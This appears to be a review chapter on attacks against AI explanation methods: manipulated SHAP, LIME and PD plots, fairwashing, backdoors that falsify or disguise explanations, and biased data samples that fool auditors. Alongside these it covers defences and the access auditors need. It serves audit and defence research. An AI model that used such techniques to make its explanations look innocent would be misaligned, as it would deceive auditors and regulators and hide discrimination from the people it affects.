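Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared concept bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on generated images. They varied the images smoothly or by switching named attributes on and off. On birds, the concept bottleneck models changed their predictions more often than the ordinary classifiers at every level of disturbance, but only the difference with five attributes switched remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler set of everyday objects and animals, both kinds of model were almost perfectly stable.

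Earlier studies disagreed about whether concepts make a model more robust. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in what the studies disturbed and whether they looked for changes in the concepts or in the final class. Most of these disturbances were random, so the results are better evidence about accidents than about attacks. They are also not evidence against the best argument for named concepts, which is that a person can catch a false one, though only by comparing the concepts with the picture.

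## What can an auditor conclude from an explanation?

None of the explanation methods or model types in those experiments resisted every attack, so an auditor has to consider who could have changed what before trusting an explanation. The survey by Baniecki and Biecek works well as a checklist. It covers more than 50 papers, which they found by starting with four large machine learning conferences and two journals and then following citations. They left out work that measures explanation quality without considering an attacker.

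### What an attacker can change

In the survey's notation, f is the model, x is one input, X is a dataset and g is the explanation method. An arrow marks a deliberate change, and a prime marks the changed version.

| What the attacker changes | Notation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input | x → x′, with f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) | Someone slightly alters a scan. The diagnosis stays the same, but the heatmap highlights a different part of the image. |
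| The reference data | X → X′, with g(f, X) ≠ g(f, X′) | A lender gives the auditor altered customer records, and the plot for sex becomes flat. |
| The training data | X → X′, so f → f′, with g(f, X) ≠ g(f′, X) | Someone adds misleading records before training, and the finished model has a different explanation. |
| The model | f → f′, with f(x) ≈ f′(x) but g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x) | A lender adjusts its model so that race drops down the list of important features while its decisions barely change. |
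| The explanation | g → g′, with g(f, X) ≠ g′(f, X) | A lender publishes simple rules that reproduce most of the model's decisions but mention postcode instead of race. |

The last row describes a form of fairwashing, which works because features can be correlated. If postcode is correlated with race, rules based on either can reproduce many of the same decisions. The survey cites Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of bail decisions, in which people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender and more when it mentioned features relevant to the case.

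Backdoors like the one in PIP-Net combine several of these changes, because the attacker alters the model and then marks chosen inputs. Some backdoors change only the explanation. A "red herring" backdoor also changes the prediction and uses the false explanation to draw attention away from it. A "full disguise" changes the prediction but keeps the original explanation, so an auditor who looks for strange explanations will find none.

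False explanations can also fool people directly. In another study from the survey, Schneider and colleagues manipulated some explanations of a model's predictions and asked 140 crowdsourced participants whether the model had judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly. The manipulated explanations deceived many of the participants, who gave 3,500 answers in total. They judged one prediction at a time, so the study is weak evidence about how often an experienced auditor would be deceived.

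### How the defences work

The simplest defence in the survey is to average the feature scores from several explanation methods. If three methods each give a feature a score of 0.6 and an attacker pushes one of them down to 0, the average falls only to 0.4. This helps when the attack targets a single method. Noppel and Wressnegger point out in *SoK*, their 2024 review of attacks on post-hoc explanations, that some attacks also work on related methods, and that an attacker can design an attack to do this.

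A second group of defences changes how developers train the model. The developer adds a penalty whenever a small change in the input would produce a large change in the explanation. This smooths the sharp bends between facets that the earliest attacks on image explanations exploited. However, Noppel (2026) observes in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* that a model with the same explanation for every input would avoid the penalty. Noppel's version therefore also compares the explanations with those of the original model.

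Noppel tested this kind of training on small photographs in ten classes, using a method that explains each prediction with a heatmap. Against the undefended models, an attacker could always impose a chosen heatmap, such as a plain square. The training cut the attacker's success rate to about zero in most settings, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by roughly 5 to 21 percentage points. One of the new training methods and one older method still failed when the attacker kept the prediction unchanged and aimed for a specific explanation, as a company hiding bias would. Ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to change its predictions, protected explanations about as well and needed much less computing.

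Several defences for SHAP and LIME try to avoid the unrealistic rows that Slack's attack depended on. One version of SHAP takes replacement values only from cases close to the one it explains. A version of LIME lets the user specify which changes are allowed. Carmichael and Scheirer instead score how abnormal each artificial row is for its predicted class, remove the most abnormal rows and compute the explanation again. In the survey's example, a model that predicts violent crime in US communities, this partly undid the attack, and the explanation again showed that the model relied most on the share of white residents. To use this method, an auditor needs trustworthy real records as the standard for what counts as abnormal.

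Certified bounds offer the strongest protection because they are proofs that no change below a given size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. In a ReLU network, for example, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so a gradient explanation cannot change if the input moves less than the distance to the nearest boundary of its region. This guarantee covers only that input and that explanation method. The group's 2024 bounds on partial dependence plots similarly limit how much a global explanation can change.

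Noppel and Wressnegger also found that defences can conflict. Keeping explanations stable hinders an attacker who wants to change them, but it helps one who wants to change the prediction but not the explanation. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the prediction does would help an attacker who wants to change both. A developer's claim that an explanation is "robust" is therefore of little use to an auditor unless the developer also describes the attacker.

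### Which gaps remain

Baniecki and Biecek found no clear defence against backdoors, data poisoning, attacks specific to language models, or attacks on concept-based explanations, which relate a model's predictions to named concepts. They also found few defences for global explanations.

Progress since then has been partial. The 2024 bounds don't help an auditor detect altered reference data, and the defence in *Guarding the Gate* covers only concept bottleneck models, not concept-based explanations in general. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger knew of no work on screening training data or cleaning a model specifically to stop attacks on explanations, but they expected some defences against ordinary backdoors to work here too.

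When the survey appeared, backdoors that falsify explanations were mostly a problem for image classifiers. Noppel reports that they now also work on tabular data and against SHAP and LIME. Attackers could therefore target the models that banks and insurers use.

### When the company chooses the records

An auditor could block the group's 2022 attack by collecting the reference data independently. But companies often have privacy reasons not to hand over all their records, and the auditor and the company may agree on a sample instead.

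Laberge studied such an audit. The company first gives the auditor the model's predictions for everyone in its dataset, which reveal a gap between two groups. It then argues that legitimate features explain the gap. To check, the auditor asks for a sample of full records from each group and uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features:

sum of the features' shares = average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B.

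Suppose the average predicted chance of getting a loan is 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men, a gap of −0.2. If SHAP assigns −0.12 of the gap to sex and −0.08 to everything else, the auditor will conclude that the model uses sex directly. If someone reduces the share for sex by 90%, to −0.012, the other features have to account for −0.188. The gap is still −0.2, but there now appears to be an acceptable reason for it.

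Laberge showed that a company can reduce a sensitive feature's share of the explanation by giving the auditor a biased selection of genuine records. Across 46 attacks on models trained on reoffending, income, bank marketing and crime data, the median reduction was about 90% on two of the datasets and about 50% on the other two. The auditor tested whether the sample's predictions looked like a random draw from all the predictions, and consistently failed to detect the fraud. The same tests regularly caught MI².AI's 2022 attack on SHAP, which alters records without trying to keep them realistic.

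The auditor can also rerun SHAP on the sample and get exactly the company's figures. This confirms that the company did the calculation correctly, but it is no evidence that the sample is representative.

This audit is weak because the company chooses the records. The auditor already has a list of predictions for every person, so the auditor could pick people at random from it and ask for their records. This would expose no more private data than the original agreement. The auditor could then run the model on those records and check that the predictions match the list. A company could still invent the whole dataset, so some records from an outside source would be valuable.

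An auditor who measures fairness directly instead of relying on explanations still needs good data. The survey describes work by Fukuchi and colleagues, who selected data so that an unfair model scored well on a standard fairness measure.

### When the company changes the model

Even a perfect sample can't protect an auditor against the attack by Xin and colleagues, which changes the model instead of the data. The attack works only if features are related, but a weak relationship is enough. In one simulation, every pair of features had a correlation of 0.3, which is hard to see in a scatter plot. The modified model kept the original predictions for about 92% of real rows, but its plots made an influential feature look much less important and gave a feature with no influence a clear upward trend. An auditor can't dismiss the risk just because the features look nearly independent.

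Xin and colleagues suggest plotting a curve for each row alongside the average. On the criminal justice data, these curves made the manipulation visible, but only when all of them were plotted. A summary showing the 10th and 90th percentiles revealed far less. The researchers warn that a more careful attacker might make even the full set look normal. They also suggest approximating the model with a simpler additive one and comparing its curves with the PD plots, since a large discrepancy would be a reason for suspicion.

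Their attack assumes that the auditor can't read the code. An auditor who could would probably spot a crude version, in which a separate component identifies artificial rows. Reading the code might not help much if the developer trained a single network to behave the same way, because nobody can easily read that behaviour from the weights.

An outsider who can only send queries is in a much weaker position. The survey cites Merrer and Trédan, who studied the case where a company answers requests for explanations over the internet and can invent a fair-looking reason each time. Inconsistencies between the answers can reveal that the reasons are invented, but in their experiments a user needed an impractically large number of queries to find them.

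### What access the auditor needs

The kind of access that helps depends on the threat.

| Possible manipulation | Access that helps | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered or selectively chosen reference data | Records that the auditor collects independently or picks at random from the full list | The company may have changed the model |
| A model that behaves differently on artificial rows | Unlimited queries, individual curves, code and weights | The change may be hard to recognise in the weights |
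| An explanation of a substitute model | Permission to run explanation software on the model in actual use | The company may replace the model after the audit |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | The training records and a separate dataset known to be clean | The auditor may not know what mark activates the backdoor |

Comparing the audited model's predictions with a log of real decisions would help with the third threat. Even with full access, though, an auditor couldn't settle everything. Noppel and Wressnegger say it is an open research question how, and to what extent, public authorities can verify the inner workings of a system that explains itself.

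### Where regulators rely on explanations

US insurance regulators already recommend the kind of plot that these attacks target. According to Xin and colleagues, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, suggested PD plots in its 2020 guidance. In 2022 it extended its guidance on predictive models to random forests and boosted trees. Under this guidance, insurers that set prices with these models should supply a plot for each feature and give a rational explanation of the relationship it shows. The guidance also recommends plots that rank features by importance.

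In this arrangement, the company under review produces the evidence. The guidance does suggest that regulators obtain a table of correlations between features, which would show where PD plots depend most on unrealistic rows. But the simulation with correlations of 0.3 suggests that low correlations in the table are not enough reassurance.

California's car insurance rules create a similar incentive, because three mandatory factors must carry more weight in the price than any optional ones. Xin and colleagues argue that an insurer could modify its model to hide the importance of an optional factor and appear to comply. They didn't test this on a real filing, but their simulated attack on PD plots also changed the ranking of features by importance.

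Baniecki and Biecek asked how attacks on explanations fit with the EU's AI Act, and left the question open. They were concerned about "XAI-washing", in which a company uses explainable AI (XAI) to appear to meet a legal requirement although its explanations are not authentic. A company could easily satisfy a rule that merely requires an explanation this way, but it would be harder to get around a rule that specifies who computes the explanation and on whose data.

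*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, describes weaknesses in explanation methods as a concern for security and reliability. Two of the paper's four authors work for the German testing company TÜV Informationstechnik.

It is hard to judge how urgent these attacks are, because the ones in the survey come from research papers. The survey recommends a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving explanation methods, similar to the AI Incident Database. In 2026, Noppel still called the real-world importance of these attacks an open question.

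### Using an explanation to ask questions

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two uses of explanations. "BLUE" explanations help customers or patients understand and accept a decision, so they need to be simple. "RED" explanations help experts find faults in a model, so they need to be faithful to the model, even if that makes them complicated. Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have neglected RED explanations. They also reject the view that one explanation method is best, and compare the methods to magnifying lenses that show different aspects of a model.

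Biecek and Samek put auditors in the RED group with developers. This makes sense in terms of technical skill, but developers looking for bugs in their own model have no reason to deceive themselves, whereas an auditor may depend on a company that wants to pass the audit. Xin and colleagues advise against using PD plots to show that a model is fair, particularly when the explanation's providers and readers have opposing interests.

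If a company's own plot shows that predictions depend on sex, an auditor should take it seriously, because the company had no motive to fake that result. A flat plot from the same company is much weaker evidence, since both an honest company and a dishonest one would willingly supply it.

After either result, the auditor can compare the model's predictions for pairs of real applicants who are alike in almost everything except sex. The modified models built by Slack's group and by Xin and colleagues still discriminate on most real rows, so this comparison could reveal the discrimination where SHAP or a PD plot would not. It requires a large set of trustworthy records, because close matches become rare as the number of features grows.
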